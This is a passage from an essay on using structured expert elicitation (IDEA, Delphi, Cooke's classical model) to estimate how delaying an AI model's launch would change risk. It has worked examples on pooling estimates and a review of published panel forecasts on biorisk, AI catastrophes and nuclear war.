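A real coin toss would also remove the confounding, and unlike an imagined one, it would not depend on the panellists' cooperation. Hanson suggests, among other options, rolling two dice and letting a coin decide if both show a one. Prices for that case alone would then reflect the effect of the decision. If launches were decided this way, the developer would release about one in 72 of the models it had decided to hold back. A developer or its regulator seems very unlikely to accept that for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

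Hanson's less drastic proposal is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that a decision-maker would otherwise accept. If the launch counts as the change, the developer would sometimes delay a model that had passed all its tests, but would never launch one that had failed. Hanson expects this to give good estimates for the rejected changes. In the worked example, the market would have to count only the random rejections, which a reader of his post had asked about.

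The developer now delays, at random, 39 of the 780 models that it would have launched on time. Three of the 39 are dangerous. If traders bet on all delayed models together, the apparent risk with a delay falls only from 6.7% to 6.0%, because most of those models are still ones that the developer had worried about. If traders bet on the 39 alone, the risk with a delay is 1.7%, half the 3.4% for the models that launch. This halving is the true effect of a delay for models that look safe. The comparison leaves out the models that look dangerous, for which a delay matters most.

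A developer that only wants advice on what to do can avoid randomness altogether. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that, for a broad class of preferences, a suitable payment can lead a single expert to recommend the option the decision-maker would prefer. The expert doesn't have to say what would happen under each option. For M, the answer might be "wait", with no indication of whether a six-month delay would lower the risk by ten percentage points or by one.

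## Choosing the panel, running the rounds and combining the answers

No one is an expert on launch delays as such, so the organiser needs people from four fields. To estimate how delaying the launch by six more months would change the risk from M, the model in the questionnaire, the panel has to know M's test results and how fast its developer fixes defects, what rival developers are planning, how criminals and hostile states misuse models, and how regulators are likely to react. The panel also needs superforecasters, who have practice in turning such knowledge into probabilities.

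In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) require only that panel members understand the questions. Past performance on closely related tasks would be a better basis for choosing them, but organisers rarely have that information. The guide also advises looking hard for people who differ in age, gender, cultural background, education and specialisation, because such people tend to think differently. A panel on launch delays should also include people with different opinions about AI. If everyone on it already thinks that racing is the main danger, their agreement that a delay would help is weak evidence that it would.

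Hemming and colleagues aim for 10 to 20 people, although the studies they cite found only small gains beyond 6 to 12. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, put the current advice at 4 to 10. One odd answer can distort the average of a group smaller than five, and a large group is hard to lead through a discussion. But these figures seem to apply to panels where every member can answer every question. If only two members of a panel of ten follow rival developers, the estimate of a rival's launch date depends mainly on those two. A reasonable panel for studying a launch delay would have twelve people, with two from each field and four superforecasters, plus two or three more in case some drop out.

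### Employees, secrets and side bets

The people who know M best work for its developer, and many of them own shares in it. Their interests differ, since a sales manager may want the revenue and a safety researcher may want more time. Leaving them all out would deprive the panel of its best information, so it is better to have them inform the panel without giving estimates. Hanea, Hemming and Nane want every elicitation team to include a domain expert who helps write the questions but doesn't answer them. The developer's head of testing could do this and also brief the panel. An outside evaluator who has seen the same results should check the briefing, because a selective one would bias the whole panel. If employees also give estimates, the organiser should report the results with and without those estimates.

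The same paper recommends that the analyst, who designs the exercise, and the facilitator, who leads the discussion, have no interest in the decision. A developer should therefore pay an outside group to run the panel. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021), participants disclose conflicts of interest in a consent form. For a panel on AI risk, the form should ask about shares, job offers, grants from AI developers, bets on forecasting sites and public campaigning for or against a pause. Almost everyone who knows the field will have something to declare, so it is more practical to record conflicts than to exclude everyone who has one.

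A rival's employees know its launch plans but can't reveal them, and a developer that collected such plans could get into trouble under competition law. The organiser can instead ask former employees, investors, chip suppliers and journalists who cover the industry.

M's test results are harder to replace. Panellists who know less than the developer may treat the delay itself as bad news about M. Koessler and Schuett consider non-disclosure agreements, but expect that some experts won't sign them and that companies may still withhold the most sensitive material. One compromise is to let a few panellists read the full results on the developer's premises and give the others a summary that leaves out anything an attacker could use. If the two groups give similar answers, the omitted details probably don't affect the estimate much.

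A panellist who expects testers to find a serious defect may explain why by describing a way around M's safeguards, which could help an attacker. Other information is market-sensitive. The questionnaire alone reveals that the developer is considering a September launch, and a forecast of a rival's spending could affect the rival's share price. The organiser should forbid panellists to trade on what they learn, publish the numbers only after the decision, and withhold any reasons that would help an attacker. These restrictions conflict with the rule that outsiders should be able to review an elicitation, so a regulator or auditor should see the complete record.

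### The IDEA protocol step by step

The IDEA protocol, which came out of Australian work on biosecurity, is a good basis for such a panel because members can learn from each other without having to agree. According to Hemming and colleagues, preparation takes between two weeks and four months, and the elicitation another two to six weeks. A developer that starts only when the final test results come in would have to delay the launch to consult the panel. It should recruit the panel and draft the questions months earlier, then add the test results when they arrive.

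In the first step, the organiser explains the procedure at a meeting, and the panellists then investigate the questions alone for about two weeks. They may consult any source and anyone outside the panel, though on a launch-delay panel a non-disclosure agreement would limit what they can say. Hemming and colleagues prefer to hand out background information only after the first estimates, because people cling to the first figures they see. The organiser of a launch-delay panel can follow that advice for earlier forecasts and incident statistics, but not for M's test results, which the panellists have to hold fixed in both answers.

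Panellists then make a first private estimate. For a quantity, such as the number of days that outside evaluators will have with a rival's next model, they give four answers:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. their best guess
4. how sure they are, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

Asking for the extremes first makes people think about how the answer could turn out low or high, whereas people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. Asking for "plausible" limits discourages useless ones such as 0 and 1,000 days. A confidence below 50% would mean that the panellist thinks the truth is more likely to lie outside her range than inside it, which people rarely believe.

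For the probability of a single event, such as the serious incident in question 6, panellists leave out the fourth answer, since it would be a probability about a probability. Hanea, Hemming and Nane recommend using only the best guess in later calculations. They think asking for limits mainly helps to improve that guess, although they admit that researchers haven't tested this enough. The organiser therefore shouldn't present a panellist's "0.5% to 6%" for question 6 as an 80% or 90% interval.

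### Putting the ranges on one scale

For quantities, people choose their own confidence levels, so their ranges are not directly comparable. The analyst stretches or shrinks each range to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. If *L* is the lowest value, *U* the highest, *B* the best guess, *C* the panellist's confidence and *S* the common level, then:

new lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

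new upper limit = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Suppose two panellists both guess that evaluators will have 30 days with the rival's model:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Range given | 20 to 60 days | 10 to 90 days |
| Confidence | 60% | 90% |
| Range at 80% | 17 to 70 days | 12 to 83 days |

Ben's range was twice as wide as Ana's, but most of the difference came from his higher confidence level. At 80% confidence, his range is only a third wider. The formula can produce impossible values, such as a negative number of days. If it does, the analyst cuts the range off at the nearest possible value.

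This method is rough, because it assumes that the range grows in proportion to the confidence. Hemming and colleagues use it mainly to draw comparable graphs for the discussion, and found that more elaborate methods made little difference to the graphs. Panellists can correct their ranges in the second round. They choose their own confidence levels, instead of all giving an 80% range from the start, because research cited by Hemming and colleagues found that people were less overconfident when they chose the level themselves.

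### Discussion and final estimates

Everyone now sees a graph of all the answers, labelled with codenames, and the panel discusses them in a meeting or online. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks questions such as "What could occur that would lead the estimates to be high (or low)?" The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and nobody has to agree. For a launch delay, the graph should show each person's estimates of the risk with and without the delay, and also the difference between them, because the developer wants the panel to discuss that difference.

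Afterwards, each panellist makes a final private estimate. The analyst usually averages the panellists' lowest values, highest values and best guesses separately, and reports everybody's final answers beside the averages.

Hemming and colleagues illustrate the process with an estimate of how many crown-of-thorns starfish live on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the outlier pulled the average up to 10.16. Three experts changed their answers after the discussion, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The discussion helped, but the median would have been 0.5 or less from the start. For a launch delay, there will be no true figure to check against, so the facilitator has to work out from an outlier's reasons whether that expert has misread the question or seen something the others missed.

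### Delphi, SHELF and Cooke's model

The other common protocols differ from IDEA mainly in how much the experts talk and who settles the final answer:

| Protocol | Contact between experts | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Delphi | Anonymous written feedback, usually over two to four rounds | A summary, such as the median, once answers agree or stop changing |
| IDEA | One discussion between two private estimates | An average of the second estimates |
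| SHELF (the Sheffield framework) | Extensive discussion led by a facilitator | A joint estimate, or an average if the group can't agree |
| Cooke's classical model | Often only training and a briefing | An average weighted by performance on test questions |

IDEA gives up some of Delphi's anonymity so that experts can question each other directly. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues argue in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that misunderstandings are harder to remove when experts only exchange written reasons. They object to seeking consensus because others can't verify or reproduce how a group reached it. SHELF's joint estimate seems particularly unsuitable for a launch delay, which experts could reasonably expect either to help or to backfire. A group that has to settle on one answer could easily choose "no effect", even if no member believes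 it.

### How Cooke weights the experts

In the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts also answer test questions whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, with stated probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many questions, the true answers should fall into the intervals in about those proportions.

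The weight of expert *i* is:

*w*<sub>*i*</sub> = *C*<sub>*i*</sub> × *I*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*C*<sub>*j*</sub> × *I*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Here *C* is the calibration score, *I* is the information score, and the sum runs over all the experts. The analyst can set a cutoff and give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below it.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst calculates 2*N* Σ *s*<sub>*k*</sub> ln(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>/*p*<sub>*k*</sub>), where *N* is the number of test questions, *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the probability assigned to each of the four intervals and *s*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of true answers that fall in it. The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least that large.

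Experts who give narrower ranges get higher information scores. The score for each question is Σ *p*<sub>*k*</sub> ln(*p*<sub>*k*</sub>/*r*<sub>*k*</sub>), where *r*<sub>*k*</sub> is interval *k*'s share of the scale. The analyst then averages the scores over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.22.

Suppose three experts answer ten test questions:

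| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| Information | 0.55 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Weight | 49% | 51% | 0.2% |

Carla gives ranges as narrow as Ben's, but six of the ten answers fall outside hers, so she has almost no influence. Ben has a lower calibration score than Ana, but his narrower ranges make up for it. Calibration usually affects an expert's influence more than information does, because calibration scores can vary by a factor of hundreds or more, while the information scores of 322 experts in earlier studies all lay between 0.25 and 3.81. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into the difference between calibration scores like 0.83 and 0.39, since they regard experts with either score as well calibrated.

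Cooke originally recommended eight to ten test questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a panel with up to 35 real questions. The best test questions are about events in the experts' own field whose outcomes will be known soon after the elicitation. A panel on M could predict how many days evaluators will have with models due next month, or how much capital expenditure rivals will report for this quarter.

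These test questions would help the organiser weight answers about rivals' spending or launch dates, but probably not answers about how likely a serious incident is. Analysts have rarely used Cooke's model for probabilities of events, and Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that someone who does well at one type of task will do well at another. The organiser could write yes-or-no test questions instead, but would then need many more of them to score the experts.

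### Does discussion improve accuracy?

Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten risk assessment techniques for AI companies and strongly recommended three, including Delphi. They cited evidence that, for known quantities and short-term forecasts, Delphi is usually more accurate than the average of individual judgements or an unstructured discussion. They found only one study of its long-term accuracy, on the mental health profession in the United States. Over 30 years, the panel correctly predicted whether a scenario would come true in 14 of 18 cases. That is better than chance, but a panel that always said yes would also have done well if most of the scenarios came true.

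They also listed Delphi's disadvantages. Forecasting is especially hard for unprecedented events, so companies shouldn't take the results at face value. Outside experts cost money, and the process can take from a few days to several months. The time it takes is one reason researchers have tried language models as panellists.

More rounds don't guarantee better answers. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues think that for any real improvement, it is important that the organiser shares the experts' reasons as well as their numbers. The main test of IDEA was a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants in groups of about ten answered questions such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by April 2013. Nobody answered more than 96 of the 155 questions. According to Hemming and colleagues, the results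 supported discussion in diverse groups and showed that past performance on similar questions helps identify the best forecasters.

Discussion might make people's errors more alike, so that averaging removes less of them. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report that in the tournament, the answers depended on each other about as much after the discussion as before. This is encouraging, but the team that tested IDEA had also developed it, and most of the questions resolved within a year. Hanea, Hemming and Nane know of no experiment large enough to show which of IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's model works best, and of no study on how much the facilitator matters.

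### The dispute over weights

The evidence for performance weights comes largely from Cooke's own work. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. They calculated the weights from about 80% of each study's test questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, while average calibration was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

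Some experts seem to be consistently better than others, not just luckier. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues still expect luck to explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of panels.

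*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* argues that unequal weights are unlikely to bring much benefit, because it is hard to find a reliable and valid measure of expertise to base them on. For a launch delay, this objection is stronger than the 49 studies suggest. The test questions in those studies came from the experts' own fields, but nobody has a set of past launch delays with known effects from which to write similar questions. Equal weights would be sensible for the effect of the delay, with performance weights used only for quantities that have good test questions.

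Cooke and colleagues also found that the method of combining answers matters more than the weights given to experts. The simplest method is to average the experts' best guesses. The analyst can instead combine their whole probability distributions and take the median of the result. Averaging typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. When the distributions were combined, performance weighting therefore reduced the error by only a little more than a tenth.

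### Pooling the changes instead of the risks

A launch-delay panel gives each person's risk with and without the delay, and the analyst has to calculate the change for each person before pooling anything. Suppose five experts answer question 6 as follows:

| Expert | Risk without delay | Risk with delay | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5% | −0.5 | −50% |
| B | 2% | 2.5% | +0.5 | +25% |
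| C | 5% | 6% | +1 | +20% |
| D | 10% | 4% | −6 | −60% |
| E | 20% | 19% | −1 | −5% |
| Median | 5% | 4% | −0.5 | −5% |
| Mean | 7.6% | 6.4% | −1.2 | −14% |

The median of the experts' individual changes is a fall of 0.5 points. If the analyst pools the risks first, the median falls by 1 point, from 5% to 4%. But the 5% is C's answer without the delay, and the 4% is D's answer with it. C expects the delay to raise the risk by 1 point and D expects it to lower the risk by 6, so the 1-point fall is not an estimate of the effect any expert expects.

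Pooling the risks first can even get the direction wrong. If A had put the risk with the delay at 1.5% instead of 0.5%, the median risk would still be 5% without the delay and 4% with it. But three of the five experts would expect the delay to raise the risk, and the median change would be +0.5 percentage points.

Means don't have this problem in percentage points, because the difference between the mean risks always equals the mean change. Here both are −1.2 points, but this result depends entirely on D, because the other four changes add up to zero. The relative change still depends on how the analyst calculates it. It is −14% if she averages the individual percentages and −16% if she compares the mean risks.

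### When the experts disagree about the sign

Two of the five experts, B and C, expect the delay to raise the risk, while D expects it to cut the risk by more than half. A developer who sees only "−0.5 points" would think the panel expects a delay to make little difference, and might choose the launch date on commercial grounds.

The same thing can happen with ranges. Suppose one expert is sure the delay lowers the risk by 2 to 4 points, and another is sure it raises the risk by 2 to 4 points. Averaging the ends of their ranges, as IDEA's usual method does, gives a range from −1 to +1. The panel would seem confident that the effect is small, which both experts reject. Cooke and colleagues consider this kind of averaging a severe mistake. Hemming and colleagues recommend it for its simplicity, but acknowledge recent studies in which it did badly. Averaging the two experts' distributions with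 equal weight would keep the disagreement visible, because it puts half the probability between −4 and −2 and half between +2 and +4.

A split over the sign is also useful because it often has a cause that the developer can investigate. Perhaps D knows the test results and expects the staff to repair a serious defect, while B and C follow the industry and expect a careless rival to take the lead. Each side may lack evidence that the other has, so the facilitator should make sure they share it before the final estimates. If they still disagree, the developer can look for an option that satisfies both, such as giving M to vetted organisations in March while the repairs continue.

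The report to the developer should therefore list each expert's estimated change in risk, main reason, field and declared interests under a codename. It should also state how many experts expect the risk to fall, rise or stay the same. It should not treat a three-to-two split as a vote, because the organiser chose the panel and one more expert on rivals might have produced a tie.

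## What panels have estimated about AI mitigations

The forecasters OpenAI consulted before launching GPT-4 expected a delay to reduce acceleration, but OpenAI did not publish how large a reduction they expected. Two larger panels have since given numerical estimates of the effects of other AI mitigations. One assessed safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics, and the other a loosely defined package of measures against 24 risks. Neither appears to have assessed a launch delay, but a developer planning its own panel can still learn from them which questions produce usable answers.

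### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study from July 2025 on how language models might help people make biological weapons. The institute questioned 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Twenty-seven of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the others knew one of the two. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

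FRI asked how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then described 13 abilities that language models might have and asked how likely such an epidemic would be if models had each one. One ability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

To find out what mitigations could achieve, FRI told the panel to assume that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. It then asked how the risk would change with these measures:

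- Frontier models have to be proprietary, so that nobody outside the developer can download and modify them, and developers install safeguards against jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving help it should refuse).
- Major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders for suspicious requests.

| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
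|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both mitigations | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar, which is reassuring because the two groups often disagree about AI, as they did in METR's pilot survey on faster AI progress. The two mitigations together also brought the risk close to 0.3% in the scenario where AI enables only 10% of non-experts.

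Model safeguards make it harder for an attacker to get instructions, and screening makes it harder to get materials. Screening can therefore work even if the attacker uses a model without safeguards, but safeguards work well only if every sufficiently capable model has them. FRI asked about rules for frontier models in general, so its result does not show what one developer could achieve by adopting safeguards when others don't. A launch delay by one developer is also less effective if attackers can use another developer's equally capable model.

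FRI asked about the measures both separately and together, which is good practice because the combined effect of two mitigations is rarely the sum of their separate effects. Suppose, as an invented example, that each measure alone would halve the 1.25% risk to about 0.6%. If they work independently, both together would reduce it to about 0.3%. Whichever measure comes first removes about 0.6 percentage points, and the other removes only about 0.3. If most attackers who get past one measure can also get past the other, the second removes even less. A developer that already plans strong safeguards should therefore ask its panel how much a delay would add to them, rather than what it would achieve alone.

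### Reading the 0.4% correctly

FRI's 0.3% baseline is the median expert's overall forecast, which should already allow for the chance that AI gains dangerous abilities and the chance that governments and companies respond. The effect of the mitigations should instead be measured from 1.25%, the risk without them. They lower that risk by 0.85 percentage points, or 68%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase due to AI. These figures compare two medians, so they may differ from the median change in individual experts' forecasts.

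The abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the rise to 1.5% and then the fall to 0.4%, but the first figure is for the virology test and the second is for the influenza scenario. Because the abstract omits the 1.25% in between, a reader could wrongly subtract one from the other and get a reduction of 1.1 points, or 73%.

Surprisingly, the median is lower for an AI that lets half of all non-experts synthesise a living virus than for one that does well on a test, though the first sounds more dangerous. This may be because a model with the skills of top virologists could help with worse viruses than influenza, or the gap may be noise. If it is noise, the difference between 0.4% and 0.3% could be too, and the safest reading is that the panel expected the mitigations to remove most of the increase.

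The conditional wording causes another difficulty because panellists can treat the adoption of mitigations as evidence about the wider situation. If major economies all require DNA screening by 2028, one panellist might infer that a near miss prompted the requirement, and another that governments are handling biological risks competently. FRI's scenario limits this problem by specifying what AI can do, but it leaves open why governments acted.

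The panel was badly wrong about when AI would gain these abilities. Most participants did not expect a model to match the top virologists until after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. An expert who had put the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if a model passed the test should, by her own answers, have moved her overall estimate much closer to 1.5%. She must have given a pass at most a 20% chance, because a higher probability would have put her overall estimate above 0.3% even if she saw no risk without a pass.

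People don't always update as their earlier answers imply, and new evidence can also lower their estimates. In a later survey, most forecasters slightly lowered their 2028 estimates after seeing the results of a laboratory trial, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. A developer that wants to use an estimate like the 0.3% should first check which models the panel was considering.

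### A Delphi panel on 24 risks

The Delphi study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is more relevant to launch delays because one of the 24 risks it covers is competitive dynamics. It describes this as a race in which developers or states build and deploy AI quickly for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

The experts came from 37 countries and answered in three online rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds they saw charts of the group's answers, anonymous comments from other experts, and AI-generated summaries of those comments. A total of 214 people completed all three rounds. Each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics.

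For each risk under each of two scenarios, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further mitigations specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

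Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or something comparably serious in one of eight other areas, such as a global collapse of democracy. These were the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for five of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | −58% |
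| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | −47% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | −44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | −43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | −39% |

In this table, power centralisation means AI concentrating power and wealth in a few hands. The relative changes are approximate because the researchers rounded the figures for pragmatic mitigations.

Taken at face value, the first row is very encouraging, because the experts seem to have thought that sensible, affordable measures would more than halve the danger from racing. Their comments explain some of this optimism. One wrote that companies could easily reduce racing by forming a member-owned insurer through which they policed each other and shared safety research, but was less sure about races between countries. Another expected companies to release models even when they knew internally that serious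 harm was likely, as car and chemical companies had done.

### What the fall from 16.6% to 7% shows

The researchers warn that a high risk can fall by more percentage points than a low one. An 8% risk, for example, can't drop by ten points as a 20% risk can. They add that experts may consider some risks easier to reduce, or may think that work on them is already under way, and the design can't separate these explanations.

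The starting estimates do not fully explain the result for competitive dynamics, however. The estimate for dangerous capabilities started almost five points higher but fell by about the same amount, which suggests that the panel thought competitive dynamics were easier to reduce. The evidence is weak, since a partly different group of experts rated each risk. The 95% confidence interval for competitive dynamics under business as usual is also wide, running from 12.0% to 21.6%, and includes the starting estimates for all five risks in the table.

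A more serious problem is that the second scenario practically guarantees an improvement. "Cost-effective" efforts to address a risk are by definition at least somewhat effective, so an expert could hardly answer that they would make things worse. This makes it unsurprising that estimated severity fell significantly for all 24 risks. A launch delay can backfire, and an organiser who asked about "a sensible, well-executed delay" would repeat the mistake by ruling that out, and would learn little about whether to delay.

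The experts may also have discounted every risk by a similar amount. Their average severity ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk, even though the risks were as different as environmental damage, fraud and AI-designed weapons. One expert noticed that many people seemed to change their answers by round numbers, such as five or ten percentage points, and wondered how much of this was cognitive bias. Experts with only a vague sense that mitigations would help a bit would have produced roughly these ratings.

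Experts probably had different policies in mind too. The researchers kept the description brief because they feared that details, such as a percentage of GDP to spend, would anchor people on numbers whose practical meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that this made the comparison noisier. Suppose half the experts imagined voluntary incident reporting and expected it to lower the risk by 2 points, while the other half imagined binding international limits and expected a fall of 18 points. The average would be a fall of 10 points, which neither half expected.

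It is unclear whether a launch delay counts as a pragmatic mitigation, because a company may not consider giving up six months of revenue cost-effective. One expert objected to the term "pragmatic", arguing that nuclear operators don't economise on safety and that AI companies shouldn't either. If most experts excluded expensive measures, the fall of about 10 points doesn't measure the effect of long delays. If they included them, the effect of delays can't be separated from that of the rest of the package.

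### What counted as a catastrophe

The Delphi panel's probabilities are much higher than those in the epidemic study, but the Delphi panel was judging a loss of $100 billion, which is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. The researchers had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some AI-related risks already exceeded $10 billion every year.

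They also concede that the different kinds of catastrophe may not be equally bad. One expert who gave 15% could have been thinking of mass unemployment, and another who gave 15% of nuclear war. A developer would want to respond very differently to these, and a launch delay might affect only one of them.

Competitive dynamics is also hard to separate from other risks because racing rarely hurts anyone directly. It makes developers careless, and the systems they build then do the damage. If a company rushes out a model and criminals use it to attack a power grid, the same event could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. One expert blamed competition for chatbots that tell vulnerable users what they want to hear. Because of this overlap, the probabilities for the 24 risks can't be added up. The researchers did not ask how likely it was that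 at least one catastrophe would happen. A question about one defined incident, like the one in the questionnaire, avoids the overlap.

FRI reported its panel's medians, while the Delphi researchers reported means, which a few very high estimates can pull up. A mean of 7% could come from a panel in which everyone says 7%, or from one in which a tenth say 70% and the rest say zero. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so the mean hides much of the variation in their answers.

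The panelists all worked on AI risk, and there was no comparison group of superforecasters. The researchers chose specialists because generalists would have struggled to tell 24 technical risks apart, but they acknowledge that this choice may have made the probabilities less accurate. People who volunteer for such surveys may also be unusually worried. That would more obviously bias the estimated level of risk than the estimated relative change from a mitigation, but it could bias both, for instance if people who worry about racing also think that governments could easily restrain it.

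The study works better as a ranking of concerns, which was its main purpose. The researchers say they did not ask which mitigations work or what they cost. They suggest a separate Delphi study to rate individual mitigations by effectiveness and practicality. A launch delay would be an obvious mitigation to include.

### Named policies against nuclear war

A study of nuclear risk comes closer to the design a launch-delay panel needs. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert estimate was 5%. Participants also explained the mechanisms behind their forecasts and estimated how specific policies would change the probability.

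Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, an interactive summary of the study, describes two of these policies. One is a crisis communications network that links all nuclear-armed states and can withstand cyberattacks. The other is a "failsafe review", in which each of these states looks for ways it could launch a weapon by accident and fixes them.

Both are much easier to judge than "pragmatic mitigations". A panellist can ask how often past crises nearly escalated because leaders couldn't reach each other, or how many false alarms came from faults that a review would have found. If two panellists disagree, they can work out whether they disagree about the cause of wars or about the policy. The three studies compare as follows:

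| | Epidemics | 24 AI risks | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | 272 experts | 110 experts, 41 superforecasters |
| Harm | An epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | A catastrophe of any of ten kinds | At least 10 million deaths |
| Period | 2028 | Five years from late 2025 | Until 2045 |
| Mitigations | Two named measures | An unnamed package | Named policies |

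Forecasters can still treat a policy's adoption as evidence about other conditions that affect risk. Nuclear-armed states, for example, would probably agree on a shared crisis network only if their relations had already improved, so a forecaster might lower her risk estimate even if she thinks the network is useless. This is less of a problem for a failsafe review, which one state can carry out without other states' agreement, or for a delay by one AI developer. A joint delay by several rivals is more like the crisis network because it requires agreement, so the organiser of a panel on such a delay would have to tell the experts why the rivals had agreed to it.

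The nuclear researchers present forecasts as a complement to formal models, scenario analysis, war games and surveys, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, an event page for what seems to be a later version of their study. A war game could be especially useful for studying a launch delay. People playing rival companies might think of responses that a panel filling in a questionnaire would miss, and the panel could then estimate how likely those responses are.

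### What the epidemic figures imply for a delay

No panel appears to have published an estimate for a launch delay or a pause since OpenAI's forecasters gave theirs. But the epidemic study's figures can be used for a rough calculation of what a panel might find. Suppose M, the model from the questionnaire, is the first to let half of non-experts synthesise influenza. The yearly risk is 0.3% before its launch and 1.25% afterwards, and no rival releases a similar model before 2030. The developer is choosing between launches on 1 March and 1 September 2027, and wants to know the risk until the end of February 2030. Simply adding up the risk over the three years gives:

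| Option | Risk over three years |
|---|---|
| March launch, no mitigations | 3.75% |
| September launch, no mitigations | 3.3% |
| March launch, both mitigations from the start | 1.2% |
| September launch, both mitigations ready by then | 1.15% |

The delay alone lowers the risk by about half a point, because it only postpones the danger by six months. The mitigations lower it by about 2.5 points without any delay. If both mitigations could be ready in March, waiting would add almost nothing. But if they can't be ready until September, and would never be added after a March launch, the delay lowers the risk by 2.6 points, about five times as much as it does alone.

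Most of the delay's estimated benefit depends on the assumption that better safeguards and a screening law would never follow a March launch. If they would arrive in September either way, the delay again reduces risk by only about half a point. A panel therefore needs to estimate what would happen to safeguards and screening laws under both launch dates. The developer can commit to better safeguards, but it can't promise that governments will pass a screening law in time.

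If another developer released an equally capable model without safeguards in June, M's delay would postpone the danger by only three months and lower the risk by about a quarter of a point. The calculation also assumes that the risk jumps on launch day, although attackers would need time to prepare.

The epidemic study's question would have missed the half point entirely because it covers only 2028, when M would be on the market whether it launched in March or September 2027. FRI's question suited measures that would be in force throughout that year. A question about a delay has to cover a period that starts on the earlier launch date.

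## From separate answers to one change in risk and a decision

A panellist who estimates the whole effect of a delay at once has to predict what testers will find, whether the developer will fix it, how rivals will react and how dangerous a hurried rival would be. She then has to combine these predictions in her head, although she probably knows only one or two of the subjects well. Her estimate mixes her expertise with her guesses about the other subjects, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

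A risk model divides the path to a harm into a chain or network of steps. Experts estimate each step separately, and the analyst calculates the total from their estimates. This lets each expert answer only the questions about her own subject. If the total surprises the panel, its members can look for the step responsible.

### Splitting a risk into steps

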